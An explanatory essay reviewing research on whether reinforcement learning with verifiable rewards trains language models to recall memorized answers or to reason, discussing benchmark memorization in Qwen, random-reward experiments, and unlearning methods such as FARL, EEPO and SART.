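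Forgetting can help people get past a bad idea. Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship tested this in 1991 with puzzles in which people have to find one word that goes with three others. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". Some people also saw misleading words, similar to suggesting "garden" for "cottage" and "watch" for "Swiss", and they solved fewer puzzles. Those who returned to the unsolved puzzles after a break did better than those who tried again immediately, and they had also forgotten more of the misleading words. The break could have helped in other ways, such as by letting people rest, but rest alone wouldn't explain why it helped most when people had seen misleading words.

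In a 2010 study, Benjamin Storm and Genna Angello measured how much recalling some items made each person forget related ones, as with "orange" and "banana". They then gave everyone word puzzles of the same kind. People who showed more of this forgetting solved more puzzles, but only if they had seen misleading words beforehand.

That last result suggests that forgetting gave people access to an ability they already had. If being good at forgetting made people better at puzzles in general, it should also have helped when there were no misleading words. The water jar and chess experiments suggest the same thing. Everyone in Luchins's experiments could subtract 3 from 28, and the chess players could find the shorter checkmate once the familiar one was no longer available. None of these experiments tested whether people who had escaped a misleading idea did better on later problems without one.

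Getting access to an ability can still help a lot. A person who stops using the memorized water-jar formula will solve problems they couldn't solve a minute earlier. But this helps only when the remembered solution is a bad one, which isn't the case for a child who recalls that 4 × 6 is 24.

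## Does reinforcement learning reward recall in language models?

A child who recalls that 4 × 6 is 24 misses, at worst, some practice at adding. A language model that recalls an answer during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may lose more, because the training rewards recalling an answer as much as working it out and so makes both more likely.

Recalled answers can also reduce how strongly training reinforces working things out. In GRPO, a common form of RLVR, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and two of eight attempts derive the right answer while six fail. The average is −0.5, and each successful attempt scores 1.73. If four of the failures had recalled the right answer instead, the average would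 be 0.5, and each right answer, derived or recalled, would score 0.58, a third as much. If all eight attempts were right, they would all score zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* that they made a model unlearn answers during training because of this dilution. Their argument depends on whether models recall the answers to their training problems.

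### Questions a model can finish from memory

Models have memorized some test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that many researchers use for experiments with RLVR, on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. From only the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%.

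In one case, a general-purpose Qwen model was prompted with only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7.

On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not complete the text of any problem and got 2% of the answers right. It completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none from the 2025 contest. If the model were just good at guessing how mathematics problems continue, it should have done about as well on the newer ones.

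### Improving with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the same Qwen model with several kinds of reward, some of which had nothing to do with being right:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself had given most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
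| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from something the model already had. Llama and OLMo models trained with this reward mostly gained nothing or got worse.

Wu and colleagues think that Qwen had already memorized the answers. They explain how random rewards could bring them out through clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore push the token's probability back up after a fall, but it can never push it back down after a rise. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and updates mostly stay between them. Over time, tokens that were already likely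 become more likely, so on a memorized problem the model gives the stored answer more often.

If this is right, random rewards should not help with new problems. Shao and colleagues' results partly support this. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewards for correct answers. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model, rewards for anything other than correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers did clearly better.

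Wu and colleagues also randomly generated five-step and ten-step arithmetic problems, so that no model could have seen them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains or none. However, these problems differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, since they are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592.

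Shao and colleagues attribute Qwen's improvement to its habit of writing Python code as it reasons, rather than to stored answers. Qwen cannot run this code. Before training, it wrote code on 65% of the problems and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random or wrong rewards, it wrote code about 90% of the time or more. A revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this increase to clipping as well.

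The habit of writing code probably explains only part of the gain. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, writing code on 90% of the problems would have raised the overall score from about 49% to 58%. Writing code every time would have raised it to only 61%, a gain of about 12 points, compared with 21 from the coin toss.

Stored answers can't be the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used freshly generated arithmetic problems to test versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its pretraining. One version started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs with random rewards, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. But of the 12 versions saved during the last phase of pretraining, only three gained more than 10 points on average, and some got worse.

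In a stranger experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The model started at 20.5% on the real test problems, and the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. The training contained no questions whose answers the model could have recalled. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

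*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers another explanation, that random rewards harm a stronger model less because fewer of its attempts are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

These experiments give only limited support for blocking recall, because rewards assigned by coin toss don't favor recall over reasoning. The experiments suggest that training can bring out memorized answers to test problems, but recall can earn reward only if the model has memorized the answers to its training problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that Qwen probably hasn't, at least for one training set used in similar experiments, because none of that set's sources appear in the published list of Qwen's training data. But the list may be incomplete. The training set draws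 on AMC and AIME competitions, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete 42% of a set of AMC problems from memory.

### Tracing recall inside Qwen

If Qwen had memorized the answers, it is odd that it didn't give them before the extra training. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for an explanation.

They began with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. To calculate it, a researcher averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the actual tokens, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

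As Qwen trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, meaning it predicted them better, even though its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. Qwen's perplexity on the answers to LiveMathBench stayed high, so it hadn't simply become better at mathematics.

Qwen processes text in 28 layers, one after another. Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the original model at different layers and checked whether the original then gave the right answers. From this and several other tests, they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers adapt to the signal. They then restored the original weights in part of those three layers. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 problems that the model had solved only after training, but hardly changed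 on problems it had always solved.

This is reasonable evidence that those layers matter for the improvement, but it doesn't establish that the improvement was all recall. Yan and colleagues treated every problem that went from wrong to right as memorized, although the model might have worked some of them out. The original model got 78% of these problems right in the same test, so it could already answer most of them. Restoring the layers also reduced accuracy on another benchmark, MinervaMath, from 88% to 72%, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete fewer than 1% of MinervaMath problems from their first 60%. Either the completion test misses some kinds of memorization, or the layers do more than recall answers.

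Yan and colleagues could also strengthen or weaken the effect by multiplying the activity of ten neurons in a layer. In layer 18, weakening these neurons reduced accuracy by 3.8 points on the benchmarks the researchers considered memorized, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. The researchers had chosen the neurons partly because they promote the words of the correct answer, so strengthening them might help even if the model hadn't memorized the answer. But strengthening them had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

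Yan and colleagues used a more selective test to get a better estimate of how much recall contributed. They built a detector for memorized problems and weakened the neurons only when it flagged one. It flagged none of the problems from LiveMathBench or the 2025 AIME. Of 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, it flagged 79, and 19 of those became wrong again. So about 15% of the newly correct answers demonstrably depended on these neurons. The others may have come from memories stored elsewhere, or from better habits of the kind Mao and colleagues found.

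### A false memory and a false hint

Wang and colleagues interfered with a model's reasoning and with its memory to test how much its final answer depends on each. They used questions the model had originally answered correctly, mostly multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects.

The researchers interfered with the model's reasoning by adding a misleading cue to its chain of thought, such as a remark that a reliable expert favours answer B, and had the model continue from there. They interfered with its memory by training it to give a particular wrong answer to the question, and then let it reason freely. They also combined the two methods, with the cue and the false memory supporting either the same wrong answer or different ones.

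On a separate set of 400 open-ended questions, the models gave the wrong answers at these rates:

| Model | False memory only | Misleading cue only | Both, same answer | Different answers: followed cue | Different answers: followed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 56.3% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5% | 35.2% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
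| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

Both kinds of interference worked on every model, and they worked better together, so neither the written reasoning nor the memory fully determines the answer. Their relative strength depends on the task. When the two conflicted on these questions, R1-Qwen-7B mostly followed the false memory, but on multiple-choice mathematics and logic it followed the cue 76% of the time and the memory 6%.

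A memorized wrong answer can also shape the reasoning. In one example, the question was which employee right is protected by health and safety regulations. The original model's reasoning led to "healthy and safe working conditions". After training on the wrong answer, the model's reasoning covered the same options but led to "work-life balance". The argument was weak but looked ordinary, and nothing in it showed that the answer came from memory.

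Several patterns held across the multiple-choice questions:

- **Subject:** Both kinds of interference worked least well in mathematics and logic, probably because a model can check each step.
- **Size:** Larger models resisted both better than smaller ones.
- **Training method:** Models that had learned by imitating the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, were easier to mislead than models Wang and colleagues class as trained with reinforcement learning. They also more often wrote reasoning that supported the false memory.

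The comparison of training methods is weak because the two groups came from different model families. Wang and colleagues allow a fairer comparison by also training two of the imitating models further with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic. After this training, when the cue and the memory conflicted, R1-Llama-8B followed each 26% of the time, down from 38%. R1-Qwen-7B followed the cue less often, down from 76% to 36%, but the memory more often, up from 6% to 23%. Some of that increase may have come from cases where the model had previously followed the cue. In both models, the share of answers that followed neither roughly doubled.

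Ordinary reinforcement learning made both models harder to mislead but didn't reliably reduce their use of memory. Resistance to a misleading cue is also ambiguous, since a model may ignore the expert's remark by relying on its own reasoning or by recalling the right answer.

Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another. In R1-Llama-8B, a small share of them controlled whether the model gave its original answer or one from a false memory. Wang and colleagues found the 5% of heads whose activity best predicted whether a false memory had taken hold in mathematics and logic questions. They then replaced those heads' activity with activity recorded from the original model, a technique called activation patching. This restored 87.2% of the original answers, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. The reverse replacement produced the false answer 89.5% of the time,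 compared with 2.1% for random heads.

Wang and colleagues also checked which answer the model favoured after each step of its reasoning. The model favoured the false answer at first. It gradually shifted away from that answer when reasoning prevailed, but kept favouring it throughout when memory did. This is closer to Logan's race between calculation and recall than to the choice people seem to make in mental arithmetic.

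These experiments show that recall can override reasoning. But Wang and colleagues created the memories themselves, by training for eight rounds on each wrong answer. They didn't measure how often a model recalls an answer it picked up in pretraining, or how often such answers earned reward during reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding answers can still improve reasoning

Ordinary RLVR may improve reasoning even though the checker evaluates only the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that it does, and proposes a measure, CoT-Pass@K, that counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

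Rewarding correct answers could favour sound reasoning without any need to suppress anything. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and get it 30% of the time. Then 75% of the attempts that earn reward are sound.

But if the model has memorized the answer, unsound attempts might also be right 90% of the time. Then only half of the rewarded attempts are sound, and training no longer favours sound ones. Recall should therefore hardly matter when the model trains on fresh problems, but it could matter a lot when it trains on famous competition problems.

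Unsound reasoning can earn reward through lucky guesses as well as through memory. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that a model can easily pick the right option by accident. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and making the model forget the answer wouldn't change that.

Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning can gradually replace reasoning with direct answers. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained models on grade-school mathematics, code and common-sense questions. The written reasoning first got longer and then shorter. As training continued, more of the final answers were right, but less of the reasoning was correct and complete. The trained models kept their scores when Singh and colleagues switched the reasoning off. They did worse on the kinds of task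 they hadn't trained on.

People who practise the same alphabet problems long enough show a similar pattern, answering faster without getting better at problems with new letters. The models may have memorized answers in the same way, or learned to do the steps without writing them down. Singh and colleagues report mostly curves, with few exact figures, and don't separate the two explanations. The decline on other tasks could also be ordinary forgetting.

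### New abilities or old ones used more often

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it can only do the latter, blocking recall might make the model reason more often but wouldn't make it better at reasoning.

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. If reinforcement learning raises its pass@1 to 80%, the model becomes far more useful, although it could already solve the problem.

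According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2026 review of the debate by Du, Tang and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly rewards recall. Liu and colleagues replied that longer training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, while Dong and colleagues reported in 2026 that training can narrow it. Another reply to Yue and colleagues, the argument for CoT-Pass@K, is that a model given enough attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so ordinary pass@k can make the model before reinforcement learning look more capable than it is.

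Du and colleagues took 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and gave the original model 64 attempts at each. It solved 23.5% of them on a single attempt, 78% within eight and all 29 within 64. Here, the training had made existing solutions more likely. However, the problems were easy and the model was small, and the original model could have reached some of the answers by luck or recall.

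In a related experiment with a general-purpose Qwen model, short training mostly taught the model to put its answers in the required format. The share of answers that were both right and correctly formatted rose from 5% to 17.5%, while the share that were right in any format changed much less. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, the share right in any format rose from 30% to 40.8%, which they count as a modest but real improvement in reasoning. Wu and colleagues' result on random arithmetic, where memorized answers couldn't have helped, also suggests a real improvement. Their trained model did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original, though 16 attempts is not many.

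The strongest evidence that AI systems can do more than recall answers comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. No model could have recalled these solutions, because nobody had found them, though it may well have recalled many of the theorems and techniques it needed. The companies haven't disclosed how they trained the models, so we can't tell from these results whether ordinary rewards were enough or whether the training discouraged recall in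 some way.

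## Does unlearning answers during reinforcement learning make a better reasoner?

If recalled answers dilute the reward for reasoning, a trainer could try to stop the model from recalling them. Wang and colleagues released a method for this, FARL (forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning), in September 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It alternates two kinds of training step. One rewards the model for right answers, as usual. The other makes the model less likely to give the right answer without reasoning first.

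A teacher might praise a child who reaches 24 by adding sixes and discourage one who gives the answer without working it out. Training a language model against correct answers it has memorized is similar, but the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so discouraging one can easily affect the other.

### A reward, then an unlearning step

FARL goes through the training questions three times. At the start of each pass, the program saves a copy of the model, called the reference model. It then takes the questions in batches of 32:

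1. The model writes eight attempts at each question.
2. A checker gives an attempt 1 for the right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.5 if it can't find an answer.
3. The program adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts, using GRPO.
4. The program adjusts the weights again, to make the right answers to the same 32 questions less likely when no reasoning comes before them.

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a question, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of the model's own attempts. For each question, the update tries to increase this quantity:

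J = (1/G) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) Σₜ { min[ wⱼₜAⱼ , clip(wⱼₜ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)Aⱼ ] − βDⱼₜ }

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in FARL |
|---|---|---|
| G | Number of attempts at the question, numbered by j | 8 |
| Tⱼ | Number of tokens in attempt j, numbered by t | Varies |
| wⱼₜ | The token's probability now, divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt | Starts at 1 |
| Aⱼ | The attempt's advantage: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation | Worked out below |
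| clip | Holds w between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂ | Between 0 and 6 |
| Dⱼₜ | Penalty for drifting from the reference model: q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability in the reference model divided by its probability now | 0 if nothing has changed |
| β | Weight of that penalty | 0.001 |

An update makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. FARL makes only one update per batch and sets very wide clipping limits on w. Clipping, which may explain why random rewards helped Qwen, should therefore have little effect here.

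For the unlearning step, Wang and colleagues use negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, developed as a gentler alternative to gradient ascent. In FARL, the step tries to reduce this loss:

L = −c log σ(−d), where d = (1/n) Σₜ log[ p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ) ]

Here y is the right answer, n is the number of tokens in it, and yₜ is its t-th token. p(yₜ) is the probability the model gives that token when it sees only the question and the earlier tokens of the answer, and p₀(yₜ) is the same probability in the reference model. So d measures how much more or less likely the direct answer has become, averaged over its tokens. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and c, set to 0.01, scales the whole loss.

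The push is proportional to σ(d). If the model is as likely as the reference model to give the answer, d is 0 and σ(d) is 0.5. Once each token is a tenth as likely, σ(d) falls to 0.09. Gradient ascent keeps pushing just as hard on an answer the model has already stopped giving. Zhang and colleagues found that this soon makes a model produce gibberish. In a test with biographies of 200 invented authors, earlier methods struggled to make a model forget 10% of them without damaging it, while NPO gave reasonable results for 50% or more.

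The original loss is (2/β) log(1 + rᵝ), where r is the probability of the whole answer divided by its probability in the reference model, and this β controls how quickly the push fades. FARL averages over the tokens instead of using the whole answer's probability, and its constant c only scales the push. FARL also replaces the reference model at the start of each pass, which resets d to 0 and restores the push to 0.5.

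*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that NPO penalizes an answer without providing a better one. *GUARD* (2026) calls suppressing only the answer under-specified for reasoning models, and instead trains them on rewritten reasoning that concludes they don't know the answer. FARL doesn't have to specify a replacement because GRPO rewards any reasoning that reaches the right answer.

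### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose four of the eight attempts recall the right answer, one works it out and three fail. With rewards of 1 and −1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.97, so the attempt that worked it out has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.97 = 0.77. If unlearning makes the four recalled attempts fail, that attempt is the only success and its advantage rises to 2.65.

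| Right attempts | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the reasoned attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 recalled, 1 reasoned | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 1 lucky guess, 1 reasoned | −0.50 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 1 reasoned | −0.75 | 0.66 | 2.65 |
| None | −1.00 | 0 | No signal |

FARL's training questions are multiple choice with four options, so the model can still guess correctly when recall is blocked. If it guesses at random in four attempts, it will get one right on average. The reasoned attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, still more than twice what it had before.

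The benefit of blocking recall seems to come from giving reasoned attempts a larger share of the update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that the update for a question equals the difference between its average right attempt and its average wrong one, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G attempts are right. Suppose five of eight attempts are right, four by recall and one by reasoning. If blocking recall leaves only the reasoned attempt right, the multiplier falls by about a third, from 0.48 to 0.33, but that attempt's share of the average that the model moves towards rises from a fifth to all of it.

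If all eight attempts fail, the multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing. This is likely on hard questions, since a model that can reason its way to an answer only 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Blocking recall would let the model learn from some of the all-correct groups, because some attempts would now fail, but it would also turn some mixed groups into complete failures. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) offers a partial remedy by introducing differences among the responses in an all-wrong group, so that the model can still learn from them.

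FARL's scoring may train the model not to answer questions it can't solve. If seven attempts give a wrong answer and one gives no readable answer, the unreadable one gets the highest reward, −0.5. Its advantage is 2.65, the same as a lone correct attempt would get.

The order of the steps also limits what unlearning can do. FARL suppresses the answer to a question only after rewarding attempts at it, so on the first pass the model still has every answer it started with, unless unlearning one answer weakens others. The larger advantages can appear only when the model returns to the same question, which happens twice.

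### What FARL added to ordinary training

Wang and colleagues tested FARL on R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, two models that had learned to reason by imitating a larger one. The training questions came from the mathematics and logic subjects of MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 1,353 for training and 147 for validation. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model with GRPO alone and by imitation of the right answers without any reasoning. These are the shares of questions each model got right:

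| | R1-Llama-8B, maths and logic | R1-Llama-8B, other subjects | R1-Qwen-7B, maths and logic | R1-Qwen-7B, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 72.5% | 71.6% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Bare answers | 78.7% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 86.9% | 74.5% | 93.2% | 71.2% |
| FARL | 89.1% | 75.7% | 92.4% | 72.4% |

Wang and colleagues report that FARL improved models by up to 22.8% in the training subjects and 5.8% outside them, compared with the same models before training. But most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO). On R1-Llama-8B, GRPO accounts for 14.4 of the 16.6 percentage points gained in mathematics and logic, and for 2.9 of the 4.1 gained in other subjects. On R1-Qwen-7B, it accounts for 2.2 of the 3.4 points gained in other subjects.

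In Wang and colleagues' own results, R1-Qwen-7B did slightly better in mathematics and logic with GRPO than with FARL, although they write that FARL achieved the strongest improvement in those domains.

The best evidence for FARL is that it beat GRPO by 1.2 points on the other subjects with both models. A model that had only learned the training questions better wouldn't gain on law or biology. The gain shows transfer across subjects but not across formats, since every test was multiple-choice. Some of it could come from handling multiple-choice questions more carefully.

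A difference of 1.2 points is also small enough to need repeated runs, but Wang and colleagues report only one result for each method. Training on bare answers, which ought to encourage recall, raised R1-Llama-8B's score on other subjects by 1.6 points and lowered R1-Qwen-7B's by 0.3. If the mathematics and logic scores come from the 147 validation questions, FARL's lead on R1-Llama-8B amounts to about three questions. The scores on other subjects probably rest on thousands of questions, so luck in the choice of questions matters less there. But two runs of the same training can produce different models, as Mao and colleagues saw with random rewards. There seems to be no independent replication.

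The comparison doesn't quite match computation either. FARL's extra step made training take 8% longer than GRPO on R1-Llama-8B and 5% longer on R1-Qwen-7B. FARL also has one more setting to tune, and Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings. Neither difference looks large enough to explain the result by itself.

I worry more about the length of the answers. On other subjects, R1-Qwen-7B wrote an average of 1,634 tokens after FARL and 1,486 after GRPO, a difference of 10%. For R1-Llama-8B the difference was 3%. Wang and colleagues think that better reasoning produces longer text, but a model may also get more questions right because it writes more before answering. That would still be useful, and it may be just what blocking immediate answers should achieve, but it would mean that the model had learned to write more, not necessarily that it had become better at each reasoning step.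 Giving the FARL and GRPO models the same token limit would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Unlearning that has nothing to do with recall

*EEPO* (2025), by Liang Chen and colleagues, also unlearns responses during reinforcement learning, but for a different reason. They observed that a model trained with GRPO settles on one way of answering, because it earns rewards for the kind of response it produces most often and so produces it even more. In their training runs, accuracy kept rising on problems similar to the training problems but fell on a separate competition test.

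The remedy works on a temporary copy of the model. The copy writes four attempts at a problem. If its recent outputs have become too predictable, the program takes one unlearning step to make those four attempts less likely, and the altered copy writes four more. GRPO uses all eight to update the real model, and the program discards the copy. The procedure doesn't check whether an attempt came from memory, so it suppresses sound reasoning as well as recalled answers to make the model try something else.

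The method did better than GRPO on average with all three models tested:

| Average score on mathematics tests | GRPO | Best other way of adding variety | EEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0% | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 19.6% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.7% | 35.9% | 38.3% |

Much of that gain comes from small competition tests. With Qwen2.5-3B, scores rose by 14.7 points on the 2023 AMC, but by 1.1 and 1.4 points on the two larger tests. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the score on one of the larger tests fell slightly. So these results need repeating too.

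Even so, *EEPO* suggests another explanation for FARL's gain: penalizing the direct answer might push the model towards more varied or longer responses, whether or not it has memorized the answer. The two methods aren't equivalent, since FARL changes the model it is training and not just a copy, and it targets only the answer. An easy way to test the two explanations would be to run FARL while unlearning a randomly chosen wrong option instead of the right one. If that worked equally well, blocking recall couldn't be the reason for the gain. Researchers could also train on newly written questions, for which the model has no stored answers to suppress.

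FARL's two steps may also conflict, since one rewards an answer that the other penalizes. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) combines both in a single objective. It adds the unwanted sequence of actions to the group of real attempts as an artificial attempt and gives it its own advantage, leaving the real attempts' advantages unchanged. The method is meant to make an agent forget certain behaviour, but it could also be used to penalize a recalled answer.

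### Was there much recall to block?

Wang and colleagues' argument for FARL assumes that recalled answers often earn rewards in ordinary training. This is doubtful because, in one of their own checks, a model that had to answer without reasoning got 26.1% of the questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When it could reason first, it got 71.3% right.

The researchers had planted far stronger memories in their earlier experiments. A model trained on false answers to mathematics and logic questions gave those answers 97.5% of the time when it had to answer immediately. The model may have had few memories that strong before that training.

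The 26.1% is not conclusive, because Wang and colleagues measured it on subjects other than mathematics and logic, and the model could have known the answers to the training questions better. A model that has learned always to reason first may also do badly when forced to answer immediately, even if it has the answer stored. But FARL's unlearning step acts on these immediate answers, so if the model rarely gets them right, the step has little to suppress. Measuring the accuracy of immediate answers to the 1,353 training questions, before and after training, would show how much there was to suppress.

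A model may also recall the answer partway through its reasoning and build the rest of the argument around it. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a reasoning model told to forget Stephen King gave an evasive final answer, but its reasoning still included information about him. Instructions are a weaker method than training, but FARL lowers the probability of an answer that immediately follows the question, without directly training against one that appears 200 words later.

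The unlearning loss fell steadily during training, so the model became less likely to give the right answers immediately. Wang and colleagues ran no relearning test, so it is unclear whether FARL removed any stored answers or only suppressed them. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changes behaviour quickly but changes the representations behind it slowly, so suppression is more likely after such short training.

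### Ignoring a hint is not the same as reasoning

Wang and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't depend on accuracy. When they repeated their tests with misleading cues and false memories, both models were harder to mislead after FARL than after GRPO. When a cue and a false memory pointed to different wrong answers, R1-Llama-8B followed the cue 20% of the time after FARL and 26% after GRPO, and the memory 23% of the time after FARL and 26% after GRPO. R1-Qwen-7B followed the cue 30% of the time after FARL and 36% after GRPO, and the memory 20% and 23% of the time.

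R1-Qwen-7B had followed the false memory only 6% of the time before any of this training. FARL therefore left it more than three times as likely to do so, which is awkward for a method meant to reduce reliance on memory. (The stated 60.4% reduction in its overall rate of being misled is a mistake. The rate fell *to* 60.4% of its original value, a reduction of about 40%.)

A weaker response to cues is also as hard to interpret after FARL as after ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues introduce the test by treating an answer that changes with the cue as a sign that the written reasoning influences the answer, but when they evaluate FARL, they treat fewer such changes as a sign of stronger reasoning.

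Suppose two students have nearly finished a problem when someone writes "an expert says the answer is B" at the bottom of the page. The first checks the working, sees that it leads to C and writes C. The second decided on C before starting and never looks at the page. Neither follows the hint, but only the first is reasoning. An experimenter could distinguish them by changing a number in the middle of the working. The first student should then reach a different answer, unless they notice the change, while the second should still write C.

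There is some evidence that models like these use the reasoning they write. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Jue Zhang, Qingwei Lin and colleagues studied three models that, like both of Wang's, had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Including the reasoning consistently improved the models' answers, and they drew heavily on the reasoning text when answering. Nobody has repeated this analysis on a model trained with FARL, so FARL could have increased or reduced that dependence.

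Wang and colleagues' remaining evidence concerns the structure of the model's reasoning. They grouped the model's internal states at each step of 100 pieces of reasoning and drew a graph of the moves between groups. A loop in the graph means that the model returned to an earlier state, which might indicate that it was checking its work. GRPO and FARL increased the number of loops by nearly the same amount over the original R1-Llama-8B, 36.5% and 37.0%. They differed more on the small-world index, which is high when related states cluster together and distant ones are only a few moves apart. FARL raised it by 84% and GRPO by 55%. Neither measure shows whether the reasoning steps are correct.

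### Giving shortcut examples less weight

A trainer could also leave stored answers alone and have the model learn less from examples that encourage shortcuts. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, SART, which uses ordinary supervised training on worked answers, without reinforcement learning.

SART examines the change to the weights that each training example calls for. It calculates A, which measures whether this change points in the same direction as one that would improve the model on a separate validation set. A is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It also calculates R, the share of the change that comes from the tokens of the final answer and not from the reasoning. The shortcut score is

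S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

and the example gets a weight of e^(−3S). If A is 0.1 and R is 0.8, for instance, S is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the weight is 0.22. The model learns about a fifth as much from this example as from one with a score of zero.

SART then halves the answer tokens' contribution to a change if they dominate it. If A is below 0.3, it removes the part of the change that lies along the validation direction. This makes sense when A is negative, because that part points opposite to the validation direction. But when A is between 0 and 0.3, the rule removes a part that would have helped.

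Cao and colleagues tested SART on three artificial tasks with planted shortcuts. In one, the task was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. The shortcut was to check only whether the first number was at least 5, which gives the wrong answer for 6 + 2 and 3 + 9. In the training set, 70% of the examples followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule.

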